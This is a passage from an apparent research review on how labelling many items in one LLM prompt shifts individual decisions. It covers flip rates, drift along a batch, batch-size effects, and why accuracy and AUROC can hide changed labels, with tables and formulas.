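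They compared each edit with an unedited recomputation, which gave the label the model had originally written in 97.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. The ranges below cover the ten combinations of model and task.

| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier labels swapped for those of another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts swapped for those of another batch | 9–26% |
| Both swapped | 9–22% |
| Earlier labels shuffled among the same neighbours | 5–19% |
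| Earlier labels replaced by the neighbours' single-item labels | 2–12% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% |
| Target labelled first, before its neighbours | 6–22% |

Both routes matter. Swapping the earlier labels while keeping every text in place changed decisions, so the labels have an effect of their own. It also matters which label goes with which item, since shuffling the same labels among the neighbours changed 5 to 19 percent of decisions.

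However, the swapped labels often don't fit their texts. A friendly comment may be labelled a threat, and such a mismatch could disturb the model in a way that ordinary batches don't. Replacing the earlier labels with the ones the model gives when it labels each item alone avoids most of this problem, and it changed far fewer decisions. But this is also a smaller edit, because most single-item labels match the batched ones. The swap figures are therefore better evidence that earlier labels affect later ones than of how large that effect is in a normal reply.

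Labels seem to have much of their effect through the texts they belong to. Setting every earlier label to the lowest level changed 24 to 69 percent of decisions when the neighbours' texts were present. When dashes also replaced those texts, 10 to 36 percent of decisions changed, about as many as when dashes replaced the texts and the labels were left alone. The model may use each labelled neighbour somewhat like a worked example, which needs both a text and a label. This reading is tentative because a model would rarely write such a row of identical labels itself.

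### Why the two effects don't add up

Averaged over the ten combinations, swapping the labels changed about 15 percent of decisions, swapping the texts about 17 percent, and swapping both about 13 percent. The double swap had the smallest effect, though it should have had the largest if texts and labels contributed separately. It gives the target a new batch whose texts and labels belong together, while a single swap combines the texts of one batch with the labels of another.

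Xie and Alanwar tested this with the probability of a yes decision. Let p(A, B) be that probability with the texts of batch A and the labels of batch B. If the contributions simply added up, then

p(B, B) − p(B, A) − p(A, B) + p(A, A) = 0

for every target. If the four combinations behaved like four unrelated batches, the mean square of the left-hand side would be twice that of the change from a single swap. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the ratio was close to two. Changing either the texts or the labels therefore disturbed the probability almost as much as putting the target in a new batch.

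The contributions also don't add up on a hidden scale where the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. If they added up on any scale that rises with the probability, switching from A's texts to B's couldn't raise the probability with one batch's labels and lower it with the other's. But if the probability is 0.9 in both consistent batches and 0.6 in both mixed ones, the switch lowers it when the labels come from A and raises it when they come from B. Such a reversal appeared in 8.7 percent of 3,991 cases, with both consistent values more than 0.2 above both mixed values or more than 0.2 below them. Numerical noise could account for at most a third of these cases.

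In 95 percent of them, the mixed values were closer to 0.5, so mismatched texts and labels left the model less certain. This seldom reversed the decision, which showed the same crossed pattern in only 1.8 percent of all cases. But the result means that the changes can't be split into a fixed share from the texts and a remainder from earlier labels.

### The first slot as a check

The first label in any batch has no labels before it, so it shows what happens without earlier labels, and no text has to be edited. In the reordering test described earlier, 4.0 percent of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 percent in slots 7, 13, 19 and 25.

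The gap of 6 to 8 points may not come entirely from earlier labels, because the first item also has no earlier neighbours in the prompt. The causal mask therefore keeps the other items out of its encoding, and their texts can affect its decision only when the model writes the label. The comparison can't separate the effect of earlier labels from the effect of earlier neighbours on an item's encoding. Some of the remaining 4.0 percent is also rounding noise.

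The result still shows that what comes before an item matters more than what comes after it. The narrow range from slot 7 to slot 25 also suggests that six earlier items make a decision nearly as unstable as 24 do. Distance from the label can't be the main cause of instability, since the first item is the furthest from its label and its decisions are the most stable.

When the target stays in slot 13 or 25 but is labelled first, the model has the earlier texts but no earlier labels. This changed 6 to 22 percent of decisions, which confirms that the order of labelling matters. It doesn't show that labelling the target first makes decisions steadier from one batch to another. Testing that would require labelling the target first in several orders of the same batch.

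### What a shared prompt does without sequential writing

A conventional text classifier takes one text and returns one label. It computes P(yᵢ | text i), so the label doesn't depend on the item's position in the dataset or on its neighbours, apart from rounding effects. The same is true of a language model that labels one item per prompt. When several items share an input, each label can depend on the item's position and neighbours, and the form of this dependence varies with the design.

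| Design | Neighbours' texts | Order and slot | Labels already given |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | no | no | no |
| Several texts encoded as an unordered set | yes | no | no |
| Several texts with position information, labels read off together | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive model writing a list of labels | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last column requires the model to decide some labels before others. Frohmann and colleagues come close to testing the third row. They appended to the prompt a ready-made answer that gave every passage the placeholder grade 0, then read the model's probabilities for the real grades at each placeholder in a single pass. The model generated no text, and the visible grades were the same in every order.

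Its scores still depended on the order. In one task, each prompt contained a question and all ten of its passages, so shuffling changed the order of the passages but not which passages appeared together. For Qwen3-4B without special training, an index of disagreement between rankings averaged 0.224, where unrelated rankings would score 0.5. A second model answered each question from the five highest-scoring passages, and its answers differed in 22 percent of comparisons between two orders. The test rules out the influence of written labels, but earlier judgements may still affect later ones, because later grade positions can attend to internal representations at earlier ones.

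Batching also changed about one in ten decisions by the commercial model Jev 1.13, which doesn't write its labels as a list either. Xie and Alanwar also considered whether models were losing track of which comment to judge. In a related experiment on Chinese comments, the effect remained when the question quoted the target comment, and when the model was checked to make sure it could copy the target word for word.

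The effect can therefore be substantial even when the model doesn't write the labels one after another. It is unknown how much writing them in sequence adds, because these tests use different tasks and measures from the experiments with written labels. A direct comparison would label the same batches twice, once with all the labels in one reply and once with a separate request for each label after the same list.

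### Models without a causal mask or a fixed writing order

Position effects don't require a causal mask either. T5 and Flan-T5, an older family of models, read their input in both directions before they write a reply. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) tested them alongside GPT and Llama models by shuffling the possible labels for a text and the articles to summarise. The most common pattern was a preference for the beginning of the list, found in 73 of 104 results, and position effects were about as widespread in the T5 family as in the others. The study didn't measure how labels change in a batch.

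Training can teach a model to favour certain positions. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that scores answer options without generating text, notes that any encoder with position information can learn to use position as a shortcut if some answers appear more often in certain positions in its training data. Shuffling the options during training may not remove the effect completely. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a test in which a component trained that way still changed 2.3 to 2.8 percent of its answers when only the order of the options changed.

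Diffusion language models are a closer comparison, because they can produce a whole list of labels without writing from left to right. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text before and after each blank. It learns to fill in the blanks in random orders, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), whereas an autoregressive model learns a single order.

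In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. They placed a block of ten useful examples at different positions among 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the block was next to the question and fell steadily as it moved away. Unlike many autoregressive models, the diffusion models gained no strong advantage from text at the very beginning of the prompt, as one would expect without a causal mask. But text near the question still helped most, even when the researchers moved the question.

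The order in which a model settles its answers can matter too. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to put the answer to a problem before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, lost up to 67 percent of the accuracy it had when the reasoning came first. LLaDA lost at most 14 percent, because it could leave the answer blank until it had filled in some of the reasoning. Dream, which started from the weights of an autoregressive model, lost up to 46 percent, so training history matters as well as the method of generating text.

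In batched labelling, a diffusion model might label the obvious items first and the doubtful ones later. Earlier labels could then still influence later ones, but the order would depend on confidence instead of position in the list. No published study appears to have measured how many of such a model's labels change when the items in a batch are reordered.

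## Do labels drift in a predictable direction along a batch?

A flip rate measures how many decisions change, but not in which direction. If about as many change from yes to no as from no to yes, the changes are random scatter, which makes individual labels unreliable but hardly changes the total number of yeses. If a model becomes harsher or more lenient as the batch goes on, its labels drift systematically, and the total changes too.

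Random label changes have less effect on the overall percentage of yes labels as the dataset grows, while drift shifts it by the same amount at any size. Suppose 15 percent of decisions on 1,000 comments change between two partitions. If each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the two yes totals typically differ by about √150, or 12 comments, which is 1.2 percentage points. With 100,000 comments, the typical difference is 0.12 points. Items in the same batch may flip together, which would make these differences larger, but they would still shrink with more batches. Now suppose that being in the second half of a batch lowers a comment's chance of a yes by 5 points. The overall percentage then falls by 2.5 points, however many comments there are.

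Drift also distorts comparisons between groups in different parts of the batch, whereas scatter only makes them less precise. If each batch holds one discussion thread in chronological order, a drift towards "harmless" makes replies look more civil than the opening comments.

Labels can shift systematically with an item's position in the batch, the kind of items before it, or the size of the batch. Experiments have found examples of each, but the direction differed from one experiment to another.

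### What came earlier in the batch

People who grade search results tend to score a document higher after a run of poor ones and lower after a run of good ones, an effect psychologists call threshold priming. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether language models do the same. They took ten search queries with passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). In each of 20 trials per query, they drew four or eight passages with a human grade of 2 and put the same passages at the end of two batches. One batch opened with passages of grade 3, the other with passages of grade 0, so any difference in the final passages' scores came from the opening ones.

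The table shows how much higher the models scored the final passages after an irrelevant opening than after a relevant one, averaged over the ten queries.

| Model | 4 opening, 4 final | 4 opening, 8 final | 8 opening, 8 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

These differences are large for the two OpenAI models, given that the scale runs from 0 to 3. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4 gave the final four passages an average label of 0.88 when they followed relevant passages and 1.74 when they followed irrelevant ones.

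Llama-2-70B matched the other models only in the shortest batches. It showed no overall effect with four opening and eight final passages, and with eight of each, its scores were slightly higher after a relevant opening. In that last setup, five queries had significantly higher scores after the relevant opening and two had significantly lower ones. GPT-4 also had an exception, a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, for which its scores were slightly higher after relevant passages in two of the three setups.

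These models are now several generations old. The test batches also opened with eight passages of the same grade, which rarely happens in a random batch but might in a file sorted by topic or search rank. Chen and colleagues didn't score each passage on its own, so we can't tell from their results whether good neighbours lower a score, poor neighbours raise it, or both.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to imitate a personality. They used ten instructions written by a language model, one each for high and low levels of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They checked whether each personality narrowed the gap between the two openings in eight setups, which had different batch lengths and grades for the final passages.

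No personality worked best for every model. High agreeableness narrowed the gap in all eight setups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism narrowed it in six of eight for all three models, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the setups were independent, an instruction with no real effect would still reach six of eight about one time in seven, so one or two of the ten instructions should do so by chance. With GPT-3.5, exactly one did. For the smaller Llama model, high neuroticism narrowed the gap in all eight setups and low neuroticism in six, so it's doubtful that the trait itself matters. The study counts improvements without giving their size. It also didn't check whether the labels stayed accurate, and a model that gave every passage the same grade would have no gap.

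### Texts and labels can push in opposite directions

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the texts and the labels of earlier cases separately. Their models approved or denied refund and claims requests under a written policy after seeing three past cases. The main test used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. One set of three deserved approval under the policy, and another deserved denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request.

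| Past cases | Shown as approved | Shown without decisions | Shown as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deserve denial | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 points on average. But when no decisions were shown, approval was 26 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with cases that deserved denial. A request may look weaker beside others that clearly meet the rules. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it wasn't just a correction of over-generous decisions. Both effects were somewhat smaller in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

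In an ordinary batch, texts and labels mostly agree, so the relevant approval rates are 44.1 percent when the past cases were approvable and approved, and 28.7 percent when they were deniable and denied. The effect of the labels exceeds the opposing effect of the texts by 15 points, so the decision moves towards those of its neighbours. But these past cases were near-copies of the new one, and few batches are like that. When Yao and colleagues used past cases modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions shrank to 9 points, while the facts still had a 22-point effect in the opposite direction. If the two effects add up, the decision should move about 13 points away from those of its neighbours, the direction Chen and colleagues found for search passages in 2024.

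A more direct test is inconclusive. DeepSeek decided three clear cases and then a close one in the same conversation. It approved the close case 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the confidence interval runs from 27 points less to 5 points more. All these figures come from close cases, and the label of an average item would shift less.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of earlier verdicts on a larger scale. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate, and meals were healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 other questions with answers already filled in. These filled-in answers were 90 percent no, 90 percent yes, or evenly split. They changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3 percent of comparisons, and the shift was about twice as large on items where the model's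 answers varied when the item came alone. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. In a check on two models, 50 trivia questions had much less effect than 50 judgements, so the length of the conversation isn't the main cause.

The direction is harder to establish. The paper's definitions and figures suggest that models answered "yes" more often after any of the three kinds of history than when they judged items alone, but Temkit concludes that models move towards the prevailing verdict, and towards "no" overall. The probability of "no" fell by 11 points after mostly-no histories and by 10 points after balanced ones, and the probability of "yes" rose by 5 points after mostly-yes histories, so the shift towards "yes" was largest after a run of noes. The paper's examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five debatable comments ten times out of ten when it saw them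 alone, and accepted each ten times out of ten after a mostly-no history. Read this way, the results agree with the relevance experiment, although the averages for the different histories don't cover exactly the same items.

Labels can appear to drift in a sorted file even if the model's standards stay the same. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with the good items first, the debatable ones next and the bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7 percent near the start to 100 percent by the fourteenth position. Because the items also got worse, the design can't show whether the models grew harsher, as Temkit acknowledges in the paper's appendix. When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant trend with position.

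Seeing an earlier score can also shift a model's judgement when the score belongs to the item being graded rather than to a neighbour. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score, which was in fact a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models graded lower when they saw the note, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points. In a test on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high scores, so the models may have moved towards the number or may just have been harsher on a text that had apparently failed before. The finding matters to anyone who shows a model its earlier labels and asks it to check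 them.

### Position in a long batch

Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, measured how scores vary with a passage's position in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to general, Covid-related and legal queries. Each query had 90 candidate passages, presented in either one prompt or three prompts of 30. The models scored every passage in 15 random orders, and the researchers plotted the average score of relevant and irrelevant passages at each position.

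In batches of 90, the two curves nearly met towards the end, so the models had almost stopped telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. GPT-4o also showed the "lost in the middle" weakness. In batches of 30, the curves stayed about the same distance apart throughout. The next table shows how well a single round of scores separated relevant from irrelevant passages for the Covid queries, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect separation.

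| Model | One at a time | Batches of 30, shuffled | Batches of 90, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63 | 64 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62 | 56 | 45 |
| Nova Pro | 62 | 60 | 46 |

A loss of discrimination biases results even if the average score stays level. Suppose a share r of a group's items deserve a yes, and the model says yes to a share s of those and to a share f of the rest. The group's measured rate is then rs + (1 − r)f, and the measured difference between two groups is

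(r₁ − r₂)(s − f)

If the true rates in two groups are 40 and 20 percent, then with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 the reported rates are 42 and 26 percent, a difference of 16 points. Towards the end of a long batch, s might fall to 0.6 while f rises to 0.4. The reported rates would then be 48 and 44 percent, a difference of only 4 points. If s instead fell to 0.3 and f stayed at 0.1, the difference would also be 4 points, but the reported rates would be 18 and 14 percent. The same loss of discrimination can therefore raise or lower the reported rates, but it shrinks the gap between the groups in both cases.

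Korikov and colleagues also kept the passages in the order a search system had returned them, most promising first, and compared their scores in a batch with their scores when rated one at a time. GPT-4o's batch scores stayed close to its single-passage scores and were slightly higher at both ends of the list. Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro scored passages far lower in a batch than alone, except at the very front of the list.

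When the researchers cut the ranked list into three consecutive batches, scores could jump at the start of each one. The passages don't suddenly improve at those points, so the jumps come from the batching. The model may score the first passage in a batch more generously. The jumps would also appear if good passages lowered the scores of those after them, because the first passage in a batch has none before it. An analyst who plotted these labels against search rank would see a repeating pattern that has nothing to do with the passages.

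### Batch size and the overall level

A larger batch can shift the level of all its labels. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find violent language in 3,028 posts from an internet forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The study tried five batch sizes on the same posts. The last row gives the average of two human coders.

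| Posts per prompt | Non-violent | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| 20 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 200 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Human coders | 70% | 22% | 7% |

The share of posts that GPT-4 labelled violent fell from 42 percent in batches of 10 to 18 percent in batches of 200. The label for implicit violence, which includes sarcasm and coded language, nearly disappeared. Within the larger batches, GPT-4 also labelled later posts violent less often, but that trend wasn't statistically significant. The drop may therefore have been spread roughly evenly across each batch instead of growing toward the end.

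Matter and colleagues treated batch size as a setting to tune, and chose 50 because its totals came closest to the human coders'. Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out, and the match may not carry over to posts with a different mix of violence. Results from different batch sizes are also hard to compare. Someone who labelled one year's posts in batches of 10 and the next year's in batches of 100 could report that violent language had fallen from 42 to 28 percent when the true rate had not changed. Inclusion rates in literature screening also shift with batching, as the next section describes.

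### Order effects on a single summary answer

In the broadest recent study of order, models gave one answer about the whole list, so the study doesn't test labels for individual items. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models up to 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common, for example whether more texts were positive or negative. They used only texts that two models had both classified correctly one at a time. In the main test, 1,100 texts had one label and 900 had the other.

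Models generally did best when the texts with the majority label came first, and more than half did worst when those texts were in the middle. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements, with Gemini 3.1 Pro showing the smallest gap.

This seems to happen partly because models don't work through the whole list. The researchers read 222 records of reasoning that had led to wrong answers. In 72 percent of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive texts from the beginning, and it typically stopped within the first 200. A model that has to write a label for every item can't skip items so easily. But skipping may not fully explain the effect, because order still mattered with 100 texts, when the reasoning mentioned nearly all of them.

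Chen and colleagues tried three prompt variants on three models, but none improved accuracy consistently, and large gaps between arrangements remained. One variant stressed that every text counts, another also suggested counting in groups and adding up the results, and the third had the model write its own instructions first.

The advantage of early texts fits the theory that the causal mask gives the start of a prompt extra influence. But the extra influence of early comments could make the twelfth comment's label either harsher or more lenient.

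### Is there a common direction?

The direction of drift varies by model and task. The best-supported pattern is contrast, where an item looks weaker after strong items and stronger after weak ones. It appears in three of the four models in the 2024 relevance experiment, in the refund decisions when only the facts of past cases are visible, and probably in Temkit's data. However, it disappeared in Llama-2-70B as batches grew, and recorded decisions had a stronger effect when the past cases closely resembled the request.

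Contrast also doesn't shift labels in a fixed direction along the batch, because its effect depends on the order of the comments. Later comments look milder if the worst ones come first, and the reverse happens if the mildest come first. When the order is random, these effects tend to cancel out over many batches.

Drift would be more predictable if it depended on an item's position or the batch size. The evidence for this kind of drift leans towards lower scores and fewer positive labels. Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro gave lower scores to passages after the front of the list, and GPT-4 found less violence in larger batches. But GPT-4o barely showed the first pattern, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. These results don't justify a standard correction, such as adding a few points to every label in the second half of a batch.

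If the items were in random order, researchers can check their own labels for drift by comparing the share of yeses in early and late slots. Without drift, the shares should differ only by chance. Detecting a small drift takes a lot of data. With 2,000 items in batches of 25, the first five slots and the last five contain 400 items each. If about 30 percent of items get a yes, the difference in shares has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a drift of less than about 6 points could easily go unnoticed. With 20,000 items, the standard error falls to 1 point.

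## Why does accuracy often fail to show the problem?

Most studies of batching measure how accurate the labels are, and they usually find little loss. But many labels can change even when accuracy doesn't, because accuracy depends on how many items are labeled wrong, not which ones. If batching corrects 70 wrong labels and makes 70 correct ones wrong, 140 labels change and accuracy stays the same.

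### The evidence that batching is safe

Pipal and colleagues make the best case for batching. They had eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. In four tasks, the models labelled whether a tweet was relevant, what its topic was, whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution, and what stance it took on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Two trained research assistants had already coded the tweets.

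In batches of 100, six of the models lost less than 2 points of accuracy, while token costs fell by about 84 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in the prompt. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, where many of their replies no longer had a readable format. On the topic task, several models became more accurate as batches grew, perhaps because the boundaries between categories were clearer with other tweets in the prompt.

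Literature screening gives similar results. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the titles and abstracts of 790 papers, 93 of which belonged in a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. The models screened them in batches of 1 to 790, ten times at each size. With 100 abstracts per prompt, GPT-5 found 97 percent of the relevant papers and rejected 98 percent of the others, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all the relevant papers and rejected 95 percent of the others. GPT-5 mini found 99 percent of the relevant papers in batches of 100, but 88 percent in batches of 200 and only 48 percent in batches of 400.

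Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when it was given one abstract at a time, finding 85 percent of the relevant papers, compared with 95 percent in batches of 100. The other abstracts in a batch may have provided useful information, because many of the relevant papers were separate reports of the same trials, and the models were instructed to include any paper from a study they had already included.

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics, using five batch sizes and eight versions of the prompt. In more than half of these configurations, labeling one title at a time was not the most accurate option, and they conclude that batching will often be better. This count is weaker support than it seems, because if batch size made no difference, single titles would be the most accurate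 in only about one configuration in five. The result suggests that batching does little harm to accuracy, but not that it improves it.

Neither of the first two studies compared different orders of the same texts. Pipal and colleagues used a single fixed shuffle. Fagerberg and colleagues repeated each condition but kept the papers in the same random order, so their repeats measure only the randomness of the models' sampling.

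Pipal and colleagues also argue that batching adds less error than the field already accepts from human coders, who disagreed on 6 to 21 percent of the labels. But the loss of under 2 points from batching is a net change, in which corrections offset new errors, while the coders' figure includes every label on which they differed. The comparable figure for batching is the share of labels that change, which the study doesn't report. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on harm and grading, with smaller models, that share was 11 to 20 percent, about as high as the disagreement between the human coders.

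### Equal accuracy with different errors

For a yes-or-no decision, two runs disagree about an item exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates of the two runs, and e_AB the share of items that both get wrong. The flip rate is then

e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

Suppose two runs each make 200 errors on the same 1,000 items, and 130 of those errors fall on the same items.

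| | Run B right | Run B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run A right | 730 | 70 |
| Run A wrong | 70 | 130 |

Both runs are 80 percent accurate, yet they label 140 items differently, a flip rate of 14 percent, even though most of their errors fall on the same items. If their errors were unrelated, the runs would have only 40 errors in common, and 320 labels would differ.

If the two error rates add up to less than 100 percent, the flip rate can be anywhere between their difference and their sum. Error rates in Xie and Alanwar's experiments on harm and grading ranged from 20 to 38 percent. Even if accuracy had been equal, the flip rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero to a maximum of 41 to 74 percent, depending on the model and task.

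High accuracy does limit how much two runs can differ. When GPT-5 screened 100 abstracts per prompt, about 2 percent of its decisions were wrong, so two runs with that error rate can differ on at most about 4 percent. The limit is much looser for the tweets. On relevance, a yes-or-no task, the accuracy of the Google, Alibaba and Anthropic models stayed above 83 percent, and two runs at 83 percent could differ on as many as 34 percent of tweets.

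Accurate models tend to flip less. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that this relationship is strong when the order of multiple-choice options changes. But a model that never flips isn't necessarily accurate, since it may keep giving the same wrong answer.

With more than two possible labels, an item can also move from one wrong label to another, which doesn't change accuracy. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave GPT-6.1-sol 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the options in reverse order. The model lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, for a net gain of six. Another 52 answers moved between wrong options, so 170 answers, or 10 percent, changed in all. Some would probably have changed anyway, because the model doesn't always repeat its answers. The test also reordered options rather than batched items.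 Even so, it is evidence that a recent commercial model can keep nearly the same score while many of its answers change.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found the same cancellation when they put about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant, made-up words before each benchmark question. GPT-5.5's accuracy on four benchmarks changed by at most 0.9 points. But its chance of answering an individual question correctly changed by 1.4 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the benchmark, after a correction for random variation. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in the academic test MMLU-Pro, the chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 26 points for GPT-5.4.

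The affected questions differed from model to model. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its performance would change, but not in which direction. These figures don't estimate the effect of batching, because neighbouring items, unlike meaningless words, require judgements of their own.

### Why small disturbances change many decisions

The formula for the flip rate doesn't explain why so many errors should move to different items. Xie and Alanwar's threshold model offers an explanation. As described earlier, each item has a hidden score in each context and gets a yes when the score passes a threshold. Let D be the share of the scores' variance that comes from context. When D is small, the flip rate between two contexts is approximately

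(√(2D)/π) × e^(−h²/2)

where h is the distance between the threshold and the average score, in standard deviations. The flip rate therefore grows with the square root of D. This is why, in the earlier example, going from 1 to 10 percent of the variance only about tripled the flips, from 4.5 to 14.4 percent of decisions. That example has the threshold at the median, where h is zero, and a threshold further from the middle produces fewer flips. If it is one standard deviation above the average, so that only 16 percent of items get a yes, 10 percent of the variance flips about 8.6 percent of decisions.

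The square root arises because only items near the threshold can flip. If context typically moves a score by a small distance, the items likely to flip are those within roughly that distance of the threshold. Their number is proportional to the distance, which is the square root of the variance.

Accuracy falls much more slowly. Items close to a well-placed threshold deserve a yes nearly as often as a no, so a flip there corrects an error almost as often as it causes one. The number of flips grows with the distance the threshold moves, and so does the small imbalance between errors caused and errors corrected. The loss of accuracy is therefore proportional to the distance squared, which is the variance.

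The same holds for AUROC, a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a random item that deserves a yes scores higher than a random item that deserves a no, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If scores are normally distributed within each group, and D is now the share of the variance within a group that comes from context, then

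AUROC = Φ(κ√(1 − D))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ measures how far apart the two groups are. The table shows the results for two equal-sized groups, with a threshold midway between them and an AUROC of 0.80 when context has no effect.

| Variance from context | AUROC | Accuracy | Decisions that differ between two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 72.4% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.799 | 72.3% | 3.8% |
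| 10% | 0.788 | 71.4% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 0.774 | 70.3% | 17.7% |

In the third row, context lowers accuracy by one point but changes about one decision in eight. With 1,000 labelled items, chance alone could easily produce a one-point difference between two runs. A loss of under 2 points, like that of most models in the tweet study, can therefore occur even when context changes many labels, though it doesn't prove that many changed.

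Xie and Alanwar estimate that D is between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and grading. On star ratings it is below 0.01, but a new partition still changes 3 to 4 percent of decisions, as expected from the square-root law.

The square-root law depends on the threshold model's assumptions that scores are normally distributed and that context disturbs every item equally. The earlier results for items with mixed decisions cast doubt on the second assumption. The threshold model also tended to predict slightly too many flips between two majority votes, each over three batches, which is another reason to doubt that assumption.

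The estimate of D also depends on the threshold for counting a level as a yes. If a single hidden score determined the whole scale, D would be the same at every threshold. But on harm, the highest estimate was 1.4 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the model, and on stars, 3.2 to 5.2 times. The square-root law therefore gives only the rough size of the effect for a given threshold. The formula for overlapping errors is exact and needs none of these assumptions.

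### What AUROC missed in the batching experiments

On the harm and grading tasks, batching changed AUROC against human labels by between −0.033 and +0.010. The change was larger than chance would explain for six of the ten combinations of model and task, but a change of this size would pass most validation checks. The table compares single-item labels with batches of 25 for four of the models.

| Task and model | AUROC, alone | AUROC, batched | Share of yeses, alone | Share of yeses, batched | Decisions changed |
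|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58% | 60% | 13.7% |
| Harm, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49% | 31% | 19.7% |
| Harm, Granite-3.3-8B | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59% | 43% | 19.5% |
| Harm, GLM-4-9B | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48% | 48% | 16.1% |
| Grading, Qwen3-4B | 0.796 | 0.805 | 43% | 34% | 15.7% |
| Grading, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.814 | 0.796 | 46% | 48% | 10.7% |
| Grading, Granite-3.3-8B | 0.717 | 0.686 | 61% | 59% | 19.7% |
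| Grading, GLM-4-9B | 0.803 | 0.779 | 47% | 41% | 16.7% |

On the harm task, Gemma and Granite separated harmful from harmless comments slightly better in batches, yet about a fifth of their decisions changed and they flagged far fewer comments. AUROC depends only on how the items rank against one another, so it can stay the same when all the labels become more lenient. GLM flagged 48 percent of comments both with and without batching, but 16 percent of its decisions still changed.

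For the four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, batching even appeared to improve harm labels, raising AUROC by 0.011 to 0.057. Much of this increase comes from ties. When these models rated comments alone, they gave 36 to 52 percent of them the same level, and tied items lower AUROC. Xie and Alanwar repeated the comparison with scores that don't tie, averaged over the models' probabilities for each level, and the changes shrank to between −0.011 and +0.012. Someone choosing a method by the AUROC of the written labels would pick batching, although a new partition changes 8 to 15 percent of these models' harm decisions.

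Ranking scores can also hide differences. Frohmann and colleagues found that five trained scorers with nearly equal ranking quality kept sets of passages that overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 after reordering.

### Better scores with worse decisions

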